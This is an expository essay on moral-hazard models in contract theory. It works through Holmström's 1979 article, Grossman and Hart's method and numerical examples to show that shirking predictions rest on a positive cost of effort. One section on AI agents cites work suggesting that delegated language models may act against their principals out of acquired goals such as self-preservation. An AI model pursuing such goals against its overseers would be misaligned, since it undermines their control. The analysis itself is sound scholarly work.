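# Why moral-hazard models need a cost of effort to predict shirking

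## The hidden-action model and its terms

A hidden-action model describes what happens when one party hires another and cannot watch the work. Economists have built such models since the 1970s to study wages, insurance policies, executive pay and lawyers' dealings with their clients. One of their simplest predictions is that a worker whom nobody observes, and who gets the same pay whatever happens, will put in as little effort as possible. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, works through the most basic case. The wage depends on neither effort nor output, the worker accepts it and exerts no effort, and the employer, anticipating this, offers a wage of zero.

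Rasmusen writes the worker's utility (a number that is higher for outcomes that are better for that person) as rising with the wage and falling with effort. If utility did not fall with effort, a flat wage would give the worker no reason either to shirk or to work. The claim to examine is therefore that a standard model predicts shirking on a flat wage only because it assumes that effort lowers the worker's utility.

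### The parties and the order of moves

The principal delegates a task to the agent, who carries it out. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board.

The principal offers a contract that states what the agent will receive for each possible outcome. The agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The outcome depends on both this action and luck, and the principal pays whatever the contract specifies for that outcome. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) sets out the version that became standard, in which both parties hold the same beliefs about luck when they sign, and the agent acts before learning how luck will affect the outcome. The shared beliefs matter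 for the classification because if the agent already knew something relevant about itself at signing, such as its own skill, economists would call the problem adverse selection, which has different remedies.

"Moral hazard" is the incentive problem that a hidden action creates. The term comes from insurance, and Rasmusen reads it as the danger that an agent restrained only by morality will not behave as it should. In the mathematical model, the agent does what it likes best under the contract, and this implies no moral judgment.

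Hidden action is not a problem if the principal can infer the action from the outcome. Rasmusen shows that when effort alone determines output, the principal can get the right effort by paying for the right output. When luck also affects output, the principal cannot tell whether a bad result means the agent was lazy or unlucky. Seeing what the agent did does not help much if the principal cannot prove it, because a court can enforce only terms it can check.

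### What the agent wants, and what the contract must achieve

Holmström's 1979 article gives the agent a utility of U(w) − V(a), where U(w) is the value of the wage w to the agent and V(a) is the cost of effort (or disutility of effort), which rises with the action a. It is the utility the agent loses by working harder for the same pay. The agent shirks when this cost leads to less effort than the principal would pay for if effort were observable.

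The agent is usually risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Suppose its utility from pay is the square root of the pay. A coin toss between 0 and 400 pays 200 on average, but it gives the agent an average utility of 10, the same as a guaranteed 100. A principal who lets pay depend on luck must therefore pay more on average than with a fixed wage for the agent to accept the contract. The principal is often risk-neutral and cares only about averages.

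A contract has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well under the contract as outside it. The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer the intended action to every other, given the contract. Write s(x) for the pay after outcome x, Ū for the utility available elsewhere, and E for an average over luck. To get action a, the principal needs:

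- Participation: E[U(s(x)) | a] − V(a) ≥ Ū
- Incentive: E[U(s(x)) | a] − V(a) ≥ E[U(s(x)) | a′] − V(a′), for every other action a′

If the principal could observe the action and write it into the contract, the incentive constraint would not be needed. The best arrangement would then be the first-best. When the action is hidden, the arrangement must satisfy both constraints, and the best one that does is the second-best. The agency cost is the loss from moving from the first-best to the second-best.

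With a risk-neutral principal and a risk-averse agent, the first-best contract is a flat wage. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, derives this from the rule that efficient risk sharing places all the risk on the risk-neutral party. A flat wage therefore fully insures the agent, and its only fault is its effect on effort.

A risk-neutral agent on a flat wage shirks just as readily as a risk-averse one, so risk aversion does not explain the shirking. It does make shirking more expensive to prevent. As Holmström points out, a risk-neutral agent can in effect rent the business from the principal, keep everything it produces, and choose the first-best effort out of self-interest. The agent must be rich enough to absorb losses in bad years. A risk-averse agent would demand compensation for carrying that risk.

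### A two-action example

A risk-neutral principal has one project, which is worth 500 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if the agent shirks. The agent's utility is the square root of its pay, minus an effort cost c if it works. Its outside option is worth 10.

Suppose the cost of effort is c = 2 and the principal offers a flat wage of 100. The agent takes the job and shirks, which gives it a utility of √100 = 10, whereas working would give it √100 − 2 = 8.

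This is shirking in the defined sense only if the principal would have paid for work had it been visible, and here it would have. A wage of 144 gives a working agent a utility of √144 − 2 = 10, the same as a shirker gets from a wage of 100. The principal's average profit is 400 − 144 = 256 if it pays for work and 200 − 100 = 100 if it hires a shirker, so the first-best is work at a flat wage of 144. But if the principal pays 144 and can't see the action, the agent gets 10 from working and 12 from shirking, and so shirks. The same happens at any flat wage, because the square root of the wage appears in both utilities and cancels, leaving a cost of 2 for working and 0 for shirking. To get work, the principal has to pay more after success than after failure, which exposes the agent to risk.

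Now let c = 0 and keep the wage at 100.

| Flat wage of 100 | Agent works | Agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Principal's average output | 400 | 200 |
| Principal's average profit | 300 | 100 |
| Agent's utility if c = 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent's utility if c = 0 | 10 | 10 |

Changing only c, the cost of effort, removes the agent's reason to shirk. The outcome still depends partly on luck, the action is still hidden, and the agent is as risk-averse as before.

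Under a flat wage, the agent takes whichever action he finds least costly. Holmström sets this case aside in his lecture as uninteresting, because a fixed payment is enough to induce that action, and Stole calls it trivial. Shirking is the least costly action when c = 2, but working is equally costly when c = 0, so getting the agent to work then falls under the trivial case too.

### Indifference and the tie-breaking assumption

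At c = 0 the agent gets a utility of 10 whether it works or shirks, so its preferences don't determine which it will choose. The first-best is now for the agent to work at a flat wage of 100, which gives the principal a profit of 300. Offering that wage achieves the first-best only if the agent happens to choose work.

Economists close this gap by assuming that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, which is called the tie-breaking assumption. Holmström states it in a footnote to the 1979 article, among the technical conditions that guarantee that an optimal contract exists. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, also put it in a footnote, where it ensures that each contract leads to only one result. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, call the assumption standard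 and argue that a small change to the contract would make the agent strictly prefer the action the principal wants.

That defence of the tie-breaking convention works in the usual case, where effort is costly. The principal lowers the reward for success until the agent is indifferent between working and shirking. A penny more would make the agent prefer to work, so the convention only saves the theorist from writing "plus a penny" after every result. The same is true of the decision to take the job. At a wage of 100, an agent with c = 0 is indifferent between the job and its outside option, and at 101 it would prefer the job.

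On a flat wage with c = 0, the principal cannot break the agent's tie between working and shirking by adding a penny to the wage. Raising the wage to 101, or to 10,000, increases the agent's payoff from both actions equally. The principal has to offer some payment for success, however small. Until then, the result depends entirely on the convention for breaking ties. Agents maximising the same utility give the principal an average profit of 300 if they work when indifferent, 200 if they toss a coin, and 100 if they shirk.

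An agent who is willing to work, in the ordinary sense of the word, has a c below zero. At c = −1 the agent gets 11 from working on the flat wage and 10 from shirking, so it works without relying on any convention. Such workers exist. *A generalization of a classical model in contract theory* (2011) objects that the classical assumption suits repetitive jobs such as operating a machine, and that some agents lose by making no effort. The standard model can accommodate much of this objection. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, allows in a footnote for a worker who would rather do something than sit idle. This worker's cost falls as effort rises to some level, then climbs. Since the worker would never stop short of that level, the theorist can start the effort scale there and carry on as before. Holmström's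 lecture makes the same qualification, describing service as privately costly "at least beyond some base level". The model needs a principal who wants more effort than the agent would give for nothing.

### Cost as a preference over actions

Holmström warns in the lecture against taking the word "effort" literally, and the mathematics doesn't require a literal reading. V(a), or c in the example, is a number used to rank the agent's options. If working has a cost of 2, the agent shirks at equal pay and needs 2 extra units of utility from pay to be indifferent between working and shirking. The number could reflect fatigue, lost leisure, or money out of the agent's own pocket.

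The agent's choice depends only on the difference in cost between the actions, so "work is costly" has to mean that working costs the agent more than shirking. Suppose that shirking also cost the agent 2, perhaps because the unpleasant part is turning up at all. The principal would then have to pay 144 to recruit the agent, but once hired, the agent would be indifferent between working and shirking, as it is when c = 0.

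According to the Academy's paper, the models assume that cost rises with effort because their subject is conflicts of interest, so the principal must want more of the action and the agent less. Harris and Raviv likewise trace the incentive problem to the agent's disutility from an action that causes the principal none. They contrast their model with earlier ones in which the action affects the agent only through the payoff, so the two parties can disagree only about how much risk to take. In those earlier models, an agent on a completely flat wage would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

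### Why the question arises for AI agents

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that economists and AI researchers both ask how to get agents to try to do what we want. This similarity draws people to these models. Dütting and colleagues give an AI system that writes marketing content as an example of an agent that customers could pay by results, rather than by subscription or per token (the unit of text a language model processes) as they do today.

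Some of this work includes the cost of effort. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) introduce the theory with a goldmine employee who shirks on a fixed wage. They give the usual reason, that the employee bears the cost of effort and gains nothing extra from it. They then apply the framework to systems in which one language model hands tasks to others. But there they attribute the conflict to goals the models may have acquired, such as self-preservation. That conflict may well be real, but it is a different one, and the goldmine result does not follow from it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) goes further and includes cost in its definition, under which moral hazard arises when an action is "costly to take and imperfectly observed by others".

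*Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. According to the paper, AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that lawyers and economists rely on when they design incentives, and their failures often come from a lack of competence rather than, as with people, a lack of motivation. A third possibility is that effort does have a cost for AI agents, in the form of computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a severe moral hazard when an agent's bill depends on its computational effort, although a company, not the model, normally pays for the computation.

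Cost in these models is a preference over actions, so one can ask whether c is above zero for a language model without deciding whether it can feel tired. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats patience in this way, claiming that an AI agent's policy behaves as if it discounted the future but making no claim about any inner state. One could similarly say that an agent behaves as if effort were costly, if its behaviour supported that. The hidden-action model cannot show whether it does, because the modeller assumes the value of c.

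## Where effort cost enters Holmström's 1979 model

Holmström's 1979 article assumes on its third page, in describing the agent, that effort is costly. V(a) is the cost of effort, and Holmström assumes that the marginal cost V′(a), the extra cost of working slightly harder, is above zero. He remarks that this creates "an inherent difference in objectives between the principal and the agent", then moves on because his main question is when extra information about the agent's action improves a contract. The answer also depends on V′ > 0.

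### The principal's problem

The outcome x, which Holmström calls the payoff, is now a sum of money to divide. The contract pays the agent s(x), and the principal keeps x − s(x), which gives the principal utility G(x − s(x)). The agent is risk-averse, and the principal may be risk-averse or risk-neutral.

Holmström borrows a simplification from James Mirrlees's earlier work on the same problem. He treats the agent as choosing a probability distribution over payoffs, so luck doesn't need a separate variable. The probability density f(x, a) is roughly how likely payoff x is when the agent takes action a. More effort shifts the distribution towards higher payoffs.

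The principal chooses a contract and an action to maximise E[G(x − s(x))], subject to the participation constraint and the incentive constraint. Holmström replaces the incentive constraint's many comparisons between actions with one equation, which holds where the agent gains nothing by working slightly more or slightly less:

∫ U(s(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = V′(a)

Here f_a is the rate at which the density of each payoff changes as effort rises. The left side is therefore the agent's expected gain in utility from pay for a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that extra effort.

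If the wage is flat, U(s(x)) is the same number for every x, so it comes outside the integral and leaves ∫ f_a dx. That integral is zero because probabilities add up to one at every level of effort, so the equation becomes 0 = V′(a). No flat wage can satisfy this if V′ is above zero everywhere, and the agent chooses the lowest effort available. If V′ is zero everywhere, the equation holds for any flat wage at any level of effort.

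### The rule for pay

Solving the principal's problem gives a condition that the best contract must meet at each payoff, apart from payoffs where pay hits an upper or lower limit:

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

- G′ and U′ are marginal utilities: what one more unit of money is worth to the principal and to the agent.
- λ is the price of the participation constraint. It measures how much the principal gives up to provide the agent with one more unit of utility.
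- μ is the price of the incentive constraint. It measures how much the principal would gain, per unit, from a small reduction in the agent's marginal cost of effort.
- f_a/f measures how strongly payoff x counts as evidence of effort. It is positive for payoffs that become more likely when the agent works harder, and negative for payoffs that become less likely.

If μ is zero, the last term disappears and the ratio of marginal utilities is the same at every payoff. Stole calls this condition for ideal risk sharing the Borch rule. If the principal is risk-neutral, G′ is constant, so U′ must be constant too, and the agent gets a flat wage.

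If μ is above zero, the principal departs from ideal risk sharing to provide incentives. The agent gets more than the ideal share when the payoff is evidence of effort and less when it is evidence against effort. The size of the departure at each payoff depends on μ times the strength of the evidence, adjusted for how risk-averse the two parties are.

As Holmström points out in his Nobel lecture, the principal knows what the agent will do under the contract before the payoff arrives. The principal therefore has no need to infer whether the agent worked, although the rule looks like a statistical inference about exactly that. The principal pays according to the evidence to give the agent a reason to work, and must do so even when a bad result was certainly bad luck.

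### Why μ is above zero

Proposition 1 of the 1979 article states that μ > 0, assuming that V′ > 0 and that effort improves the distribution of payoffs.

With a risk-neutral principal, pay would be flat if μ were zero. The agent's equation would then require V′(a) = 0, which contradicts V′ > 0, so μ isn't zero. Holmström uses the same argument in his lecture for an agent with two possible actions. If μ were zero, the agent would choose the one with the lower effort cost, which violates the incentive constraint. The full proof also rules out a negative μ.

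The cost of effort plays a less visible part in that proof. Suppose μ were zero or negative. The principal would then gain if the agent worked harder under the existing contract. At a best contract with effort somewhere between its limits, the expense of strengthening the agent's incentives must offset this gain, since otherwise the principal would have asked for more effort. That expense is multiplied by μ in the calculation, so it can offset the gain only if μ is positive.

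When effort costs the agent nothing, flat pay satisfies the incentive constraint at any level of effort. The principal can therefore ask for more effort without paying more, so effort rises to its upper limit. The balancing argument no longer applies at that limit, and μ, the multiplier on the incentive constraint, can be zero without contradicting the rest of the problem.

Holmström writes in footnote 13 that "V′ > 0 is essential", meaning that more effort must be more costly to the agent. He gives an extreme case in which effort is free up to a ceiling ā and infinitely costly beyond it. The first-best, which requires effort ā, is then achievable. The agent will choose ā under the contract that shares risk optimally, so the principal doesn't need to distort pay.

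Whether the agent strictly prefers ā depends on the principal's attitude to risk, which the footnote does not discuss. With a risk-neutral principal, ideal risk sharing means a flat wage, so the agent is indifferent among all costless levels of effort and picks ā only because of the tie-breaking assumption. With a risk-averse principal, the two parties split the risk, and the agent's ideal share rises with the payoff, as Harris and Raviv show. An agent with costless effort would then strictly prefer ā because more effort raises average pay, so a contract written purely to share risk would also lead the agent to choose ā.

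One reason to treat free effort separately, rather than set V′ = 0 in the formulas, is that Holmström's derivation assumes the agent has a single best action under the optimal contract. He says in another footnote that he cannot justify this assumption in general, and it fails under flat pay and free effort because every action is then equally good for the agent. We can still check the result directly, because with a risk-neutral principal and free effort, a flat wage plus the highest effort is the first-best, and no hidden-action contract can improve on the first-best.

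### The repairman

The article includes one worked example. A repairman maintains a machine that earns one unit of money per unit of time until it breaks down, so the payoff x is the time to breakdown. This time follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the repairman's effort a. Under this distribution, the chance of a breakdown in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running. The principal is risk-neutral. The repairman gets utility 2√w from a wage w, and his cost of effort is a².

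Holmström measures welfare as the principal's average profit plus λ times the repairman's utility. He sets λ at 1/2, so each unit of the repairman's utility counts as half a unit of money.

In the first-best, pay is flat. Since U′(w) = 1/√w, the pay rule reduces to √s = λ = 1/2, so the wage is 1/4. Another unit of effort adds 1 to the average payoff and has a marginal cost of 2a to the repairman. Weighted by 1/2, that cost is (1/2) × 2a = a, which equals the added payoff at a = 1. The principal keeps 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 on average. The repairman gets utility of 2 × 1/2 = 1 from his wage and loses 1 to effort, so his net utility is zero and welfare is 3/4.

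When effort is hidden, pay has to depend on the breakdown time. For this distribution f_a/f equals (x − a)/a², so a machine that outlasts its expected life is evidence of effort. The pay rule becomes:

√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a²

If the repairman works a little harder, the average of √s rises at the rate μ/a², and his utility from pay rises at twice that rate. At his chosen effort, the second rate must equal his marginal cost of effort, so 2μ/a² = V′(a) = 2a, which gives μ = a³. So μ is the marginal cost of effort multiplied by a²/2.

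The principal's choice of effort then satisfies 4a³ + 2λa = 1. When λ = 1/2, the solution is a = 1/2, so the repairman works half as hard as in the first-best. His pay is (x + 1/2)²/4, which is 1/16 if the machine fails immediately and rises faster the longer the machine runs. Average pay is 5/16, which leaves the principal an average profit of 1/2 − 5/16 = 3/16. The repairman's utility is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Welfare is 3/16 + 3/8 = 9/16, so the agency cost is 3/16.

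This comparison holds λ fixed, not the repairman's utility, which is higher in the second-best (3/4) than in the first-best (0). Holmström says in a note to his lecture that the ideal risk-sharing contract for a given λ is usually not the one that just meets the agent's participation constraint. If the repairman had to get 3/4 in both cases, observing his effort would raise the principal's average profit from 0.19 to about 0.32, so the agency cost is substantial on either measure.

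### The repairman when effort is cheaper

Holmström's example fixes the cost of effort at a². The calculation here extends it by using a cost of k·a², where k = 1 is his case and k = 0 makes effort free, and by capping effort at 1. Without the cap, first-best effort would be 1/k, which grows without limit as k shrinks, so k = 0 would need separate treatment.

For any k up to 1, first-best effort is now 1 and the wage is 1/4. First-best welfare is 5/4 − k/2.

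With hidden effort, the repairman's equation gives μ = k·a³. Average pay is the square of the average of √s plus its variance, which comes to 1/4 + k²a⁴. Second-best welfare is therefore:

a + 1/4 − k·a²/2 − k²a⁴

Setting k = 1 and a = 1/2 gives 9/16, as it should. The slope of this expression at a = 1 is 1 − k − 4k², which is positive when k is below (√17 − 1)/8, or about 0.39. Below that value, the principal wants the full effort of 1 even though effort is hidden, and welfare is 5/4 − k/2 − k². This is k² less than first-best welfare, so the agency cost is k².

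| Cost factor k | Second-best effort | Average second-best pay | First-best welfare | Second-best welfare | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

In the bottom three rows, the repairman works as hard as in the first-best, and his utility is 1 − k in both arrangements. Because his utility is the same, k² is the principal's lost profit, which is the extra pay the repairman needs to compensate him for an uncertain income.

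The loss shrinks faster than the cost of effort. Halving k halves how much √s has to vary with the breakdown time, and the compensation for risk depends on the square of that variation. An agent who finds effort a tenth as unpleasant as another therefore causes a hundredth of the loss, as long as k is below 0.39 for both. Above 0.39, the principal settles for less effort and the loss no longer follows this pattern. It is slightly larger at k = 0.5 than at k = 1, because the effort the principal gives up is worth more, net of its cost, when k is lower.

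At an effort of 1, μ equals k, so it falls to zero along with the cost. In footnote 13, Holmström expects a larger V″ (a marginal cost that rises more steeply) to go with a smaller μ and a smaller welfare loss. The repairman example seems to conflict with this because raising k makes the marginal cost higher as well as steeper, so the example shows the two effects together. The k = 0 row, with ā = 1, is Holmström's extreme case, in which the marginal cost is zero until effort reaches the ceiling, where it rises sharply.

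### The value of information about effort

Much of the article's influence comes from its Proposition 3, which economists call the informativeness principle. Suppose the principal can observe a signal y in addition to the payoff. Then y allows a better contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's action beyond what the payoff reveals. The signal can be very noisy. Holmström concludes that even casual supervision of an agent can benefit both parties, provided the supervision is free.

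Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) studied the same question at the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits both Shavell and Holmström with proving that informative signals have value, and Holmström with also proving that uninformative signals have none.

Holmström illustrates the principle by giving the repairman's machine a second component, which the repairman cannot influence. The machine stops when either component fails. If nobody can tell which one failed, the repairman's pay can depend only on how long the machine ran. If the principal can tell, the repairman should get more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control.

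Suppose the second component also has an average life of 1, and the principal wants an effort of 1 at cost factor k. By the same method, the extra pay for risk is 4k² if the cause of the breakdown is unknown and 2k² if it is known. Identifying the broken part therefore saves the principal 0.005 per machine at k = 0.05, but nothing at k = 0, because the repairman then gets a flat wage whichever part broke.

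The same thing happens in the general proof. Take the best contract that ignores y. For a given payoff x, some values of y are stronger evidence of effort than the others. Let the principal pay slightly more when one of these values occurs and slightly less otherwise, keeping average pay at that x unchanged. For a small enough change, the added risk has no first-order effect on either party. The principal's gain at that payoff is:

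μ · U′(s(x)) · (raise) · (probability of getting it) · (difference in evidence)

The difference in evidence is the gap in f_a/f between the signals that earn the raise and those that don't. Holmström concludes that the gain from tying pay to the signal is positive, citing Proposition 1 for μ > 0, where μ is the multiplier on the agent's incentive constraint. If effort is free, μ is zero, so the gain is also zero no matter how accurate the signal is.

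The same conclusion follows without the proof. Holmström notes that no signal about the action can be worth more than seeing the action itself. Seeing the action gives the principal the first-best, so the most a principal should pay for monitoring is the agency cost. For the repairman with one component, this limit is 0.04 at k = 0.2 and 0.01 at k = 0.1, compared with an average payoff of 1. At k = 0 the limit is zero, so the principal should pay nothing even for a perfect record of what the repairman did. This applies to monitoring meant to make the agent work. An agent with other motives for acting against the principal's interests could still be worth watching.

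In Holmström's insurance example, a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much the burglars take. Whether a burglary happened is therefore evidence about the precautions, and the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The best policy has a fixed deductible, and the insurer pays the rest of the loss. The deductible follows from μ > 0, where μ is the multiplier on the incentive constraint. If locking the door took no effort, a risk-neutral insurer should offer full cover with no deductible.

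Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb write that the informativeness principle is believed to be the most robust result in the moral-hazard literature, but it has exceptions. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, which does not replace the incentive constraint with a single equation, shows that an informative signal can be worthless if the agent is tempted by several alternative actions at once and adjusting pay to discourage one makes another more tempting by the same amount. These exceptions require an exact coincidence in the numbers, so they hardly weaken the principle in practice. Here too, a signal is valuable because it helps the principal relax an incentive constraint that forces a distortion in pay, and no incentive constraint does so when effort is costless and the wage is flat.

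### When the agent is risk-neutral

Costly effort alone doesn't produce an agency cost if the agent is risk-neutral, because the agent can rent the business from the principal. Harris and Raviv prove that this contract does as well as if the principal could observe everything. Holmström relies on their result and therefore assumes a risk-averse agent from the start.

Suppose the repairman were risk-neutral, with utility w − a² and an outside option of zero. The average payoff minus the cost of effort is a − a², which is highest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If the repairman pays the principal 1/4 and keeps everything the machine earns, he chooses a to maximise a − a² − 1/4, so he picks 1/2. The principal gets 1/4 for certain, which is the entire surplus. Hiding the action therefore causes no loss, even though effort has a positive marginal cost of 1 at a = 1/2.

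If U′ and G′ are both constant, the left side of the pay rule is the same at every payoff under any contract, which again requires μ = 0. Incentives work by exposing the agent to risk, and this agent doesn't mind risk, so they cause no loss.

So μ is zero both when effort is free and when the agent is risk-neutral, but the contracts are very different. When effort is free, a flat wage is enough, given the tie-breaking assumption. The risk-neutral repairman works only because he bears every gain and loss himself.

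The role of costly effort is easy to miss in the literature. Harris and Raviv, for example, state that monitoring yields gains if and only if the agent is risk-averse and luck is unobservable. They don't list costly effort because they have already built it into the agent's utility function.

In some other cases, the principal can reach the first-best even though effort is costly. Holmström's lecture gives an example in which the payoff is effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, so a payoff below the intended effort proves shirking. The principal can pay a flat wage and threaten a severe penalty for any such payoff. An agent who does the work never faces the penalty, so the scheme works even if the agent is risk-averse. Holmström's 1979 model rules out this scheme by assuming that effort changes how likely the payoffs are but not which payoffs are possible.

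The risk-neutral agent's contract also works only if he can cover losses. The repairman who pays 1/4 for the machine's earnings gets back less than that about 39% of the time, when the machine breaks down early. If it fails at once, he loses the full 1/4, so a repairman with no savings cannot take this contract even if he is risk-neutral.

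## What it costs to induce work: Grossman and Hart, rents and dismissal threats

Holmström's 1979 pay rule depends on replacing the full incentive constraint with a single equation. That equation can hold at one effort level even when the agent prefers a very different one, so a contract can satisfy it while the agent does something else. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Grossman and Hart (1983) credit James Mirrlees with showing that this shortcut is generally invalid, and they offer a method that avoids it. Their method calculates what the principal must pay to induce each action, which makes it easy to see how much of that payment is due to the cost of effort.

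### The price of an action

For each action, the principal finds the cheapest contract under which the agent would choose it. The principal then subtracts the average pay under that contract from the action's average output, and picks the action with the largest difference. Holmström's *Lecture Slides* (2016) divide the problem into the same two steps.

Grossman and Hart show that the search for the cheapest contract is a convex programming problem. Such a problem has no false bottoms: if no small change to a contract makes it cheaper, no large change will either. The search takes this form when the principal chooses utilities instead of wages. Suppose there is a finite list of outcomes. Write p_i(a) for the probability of outcome i under action a, u_i for the utility the agent gets from its pay after that outcome, and h(u) for the wage that gives utility u. With the square-root utility of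 the earlier two-action example, h(u) = u². To get action a, the principal minimises average pay, Σ p_i(a)·h(u_i), subject to:

- Participation: Σ p_i(a)·u_i − V(a) ≥ Ū
- Incentive: Σ p_i(a)·u_i − V(a) ≥ Σ p_i(a′)·u_i − V(a′), for every other action a′

Both constraints are linear in the utilities, because each utility is multiplied by a fixed probability. Average pay rises at an increasing rate with utility, because a risk-averse agent needs more and more money for each extra unit. The problem is therefore convex. Grossman and Hart need the agent's utility to be separable to get this result, with one part for pay and another for the action, as in U(w) − V(a). This assumption rules out an agent who becomes more risk-averse when tired.

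The cost of effort, V(a), appears in two constraints. In the participation constraint, the principal must compensate the agent for V(a), whether or not anyone can see the work. In the incentive constraint, only the difference V(a) − V(a′) matters, and it determines how much pay must vary across outcomes.

### When hidden action costs nothing

If the principal could observe the action, it would pay a flat wage of h(Ū + V(a)). When the principal is risk-neutral and the agent is risk-averse, hiding the action can raise this cost but not lower it, because the agent demands compensation for any variation in pay. The cost stays the same only if the agent receives the same wage for every outcome that a can produce. Hidden action is therefore harmless exactly when such a contract can keep the agent from choosing another action.

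An agent on a flat wage takes the action they find least costly, so the principal can induce that action without tying pay to results. If all actions cost the agent the same, as they do when the cost of effort is zero, the principal can get whichever action it prefers for the same flat wage, assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor.

The principal can also get a more costly action, *a*, at the first-best cost if every less costly action might produce an outcome that *a* never produces. The principal pays a flat wage after any outcome that *a* can produce and imposes a severe penalty after any other, as in Holmström's example of a payoff that proves shirking. If a less costly action saves the agent 2 units of utility and produces one of these other outcomes one time in a hundred, the penalty must be at least 200 units. An agent with square-root utility and a wage of 144 loses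 only 12 units if the wage drops to zero, so no sufficient penalty exists for that agent.

Suppose the principal wants the agent to take action a, but another action takes less effort and leads only to outcomes that a could also have produced. A fixed wage over those outcomes pays the agent the same either way, so the agent takes the easier action. Hidden action must then cost the principal something, unless the agent is risk-neutral and can afford to rent the business.

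These conditions need to hold only for the action the principal would choose in the first-best. If a law firm wants its night clerk to sit by the telephone, and that is also what the clerk finds easiest, the firm loses nothing by being unable to watch the clerk.

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) names conflicting objectives and private information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. If every level of effort has the same cost to the agent, the conflict disappears, but the information is still private.

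### The two-action example, solved

The earlier example can now have its contract. The project is worth 500 if it succeeds, which happens with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it shirks. Let u_S and u_F be the agent's utility from pay after success and after failure. The agent works if

0.8u_S + 0.2u_F − c ≥ 0.4u_S + 0.6u_F

which simplifies to u_S − u_F ≥ c/0.4. The gap must be at least 2.5c, because working raises the chance of success by only 0.4 and the agent must recover the whole of c through that chance. The participation constraint requires 0.8u_S + 0.2u_F = 10 + c. Together they give u_S = 10 + 1.5c and u_F = 10 − c.

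Since a utility of u costs the principal u², average pay equals the variance of utility plus the square of its average. The average is 10 + c and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (2.5c)² = c², so average pay is 100 + 20c + 2c². If the principal could see the agent work, it would pay a flat (10 + c)², or 100 + 20c + c², which is c² less.

At c = 2 the principal pays the agent 169 after success and 64 after failure, an average of 148. If work were observable, the wage would be 144. The principal chooses to induce work because its average profit is then 252, compared with 100 from a shirker on a flat wage. The table gives the cost of inducing work at other values of c. Its last column gives the agency cost after the principal has chosen the action it prefers.

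| Cost of effort c | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay, hidden work | Wage, observable work | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 169 | 64 | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| 5 | 306 | 25 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 7 | 420 | 9 | 338 | 289 | 11 |
| 8 | 484 | 4 | 388 | 324 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the agency cost no longer equals c² because the principal stops inducing work. At c = 7, inducing hidden work would leave a profit of 62, so the principal pays a flat 100, accepts shirking and makes 100. It would make 111 if it could observe work, so the agency cost is 11. The same reasoning applies for any c between about 6.2 and 7.3. Above 7.3, the principal would not pay for work even if it could observe it. Shirking is then the first-best action, and the agency cost is again zero.

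The extra pay for risk also depends on how well the outcome reveals effort. If a shirker succeeded 60% of the time instead of 40%, working would raise the chance of success by only 0.2, so the utility gap would have to be 5c and the extra pay would be 4c². That is 16 instead of 4 when c = 2, but it is still zero when c = 0, whatever a shirker's chance of success.

### Limited liability and the agent's rent

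The agent does not benefit from the agency cost in this example. Its average utility is 10, the same as it could get elsewhere, and the extra pay only makes up for the risk. If a contract gave it more than 10, the principal could save money by lowering u_S and u_F by the same amount, without changing the gap between them. The argument is less obvious when pay and effort interact in the agent's utility. Krulce (1992), in a dissertation on the participation constraint, finds that the agent still gets exactly its outside option if its risk aversion does not increase with its action. In computer simulations where this condition fails, the agent still usually gets exactly its outside option.

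The agent earns a rent when something stops the principal from cutting pay, such as limited liability, which sets a minimum on what the agent can be paid. Limited liability can leave a rent even to a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average pay minus the cost of effort. The next example uses such an agent and keeps the same project and probabilities, but effort now costs 20 in money, the outside option is worth nothing, and pay cannot go below zero.

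The principal pays nothing after failure and a bonus after success. Working raises the chance of the bonus by 0.4 and has an effort cost of 20, so the bonus must be at least 20/0.4 = 50 to induce work. With a bonus of 50, an agent who works gets 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, or 20 net of the cost of effort. That 20 is a rent, because the agent would have worked for an average of 20 if shirking gave it no chance of the bonus.

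It does have a better way. An agent who shirks collects the bonus 40% of the time, which is worth 20, and puts in no effort. The principal must leave a working agent at least as well off as that. With p_high and p_low for the probability of success with and without effort, the bonus is c/(p_high − p_low) and the rent is:

c × p_low/(p_high − p_low)

If nobody could succeed without effort, p_low would be zero, only agents who worked would collect the bonus, and there would be no rent. There is also no rent if c is zero, because the principal then doesn't need to offer a bonus.

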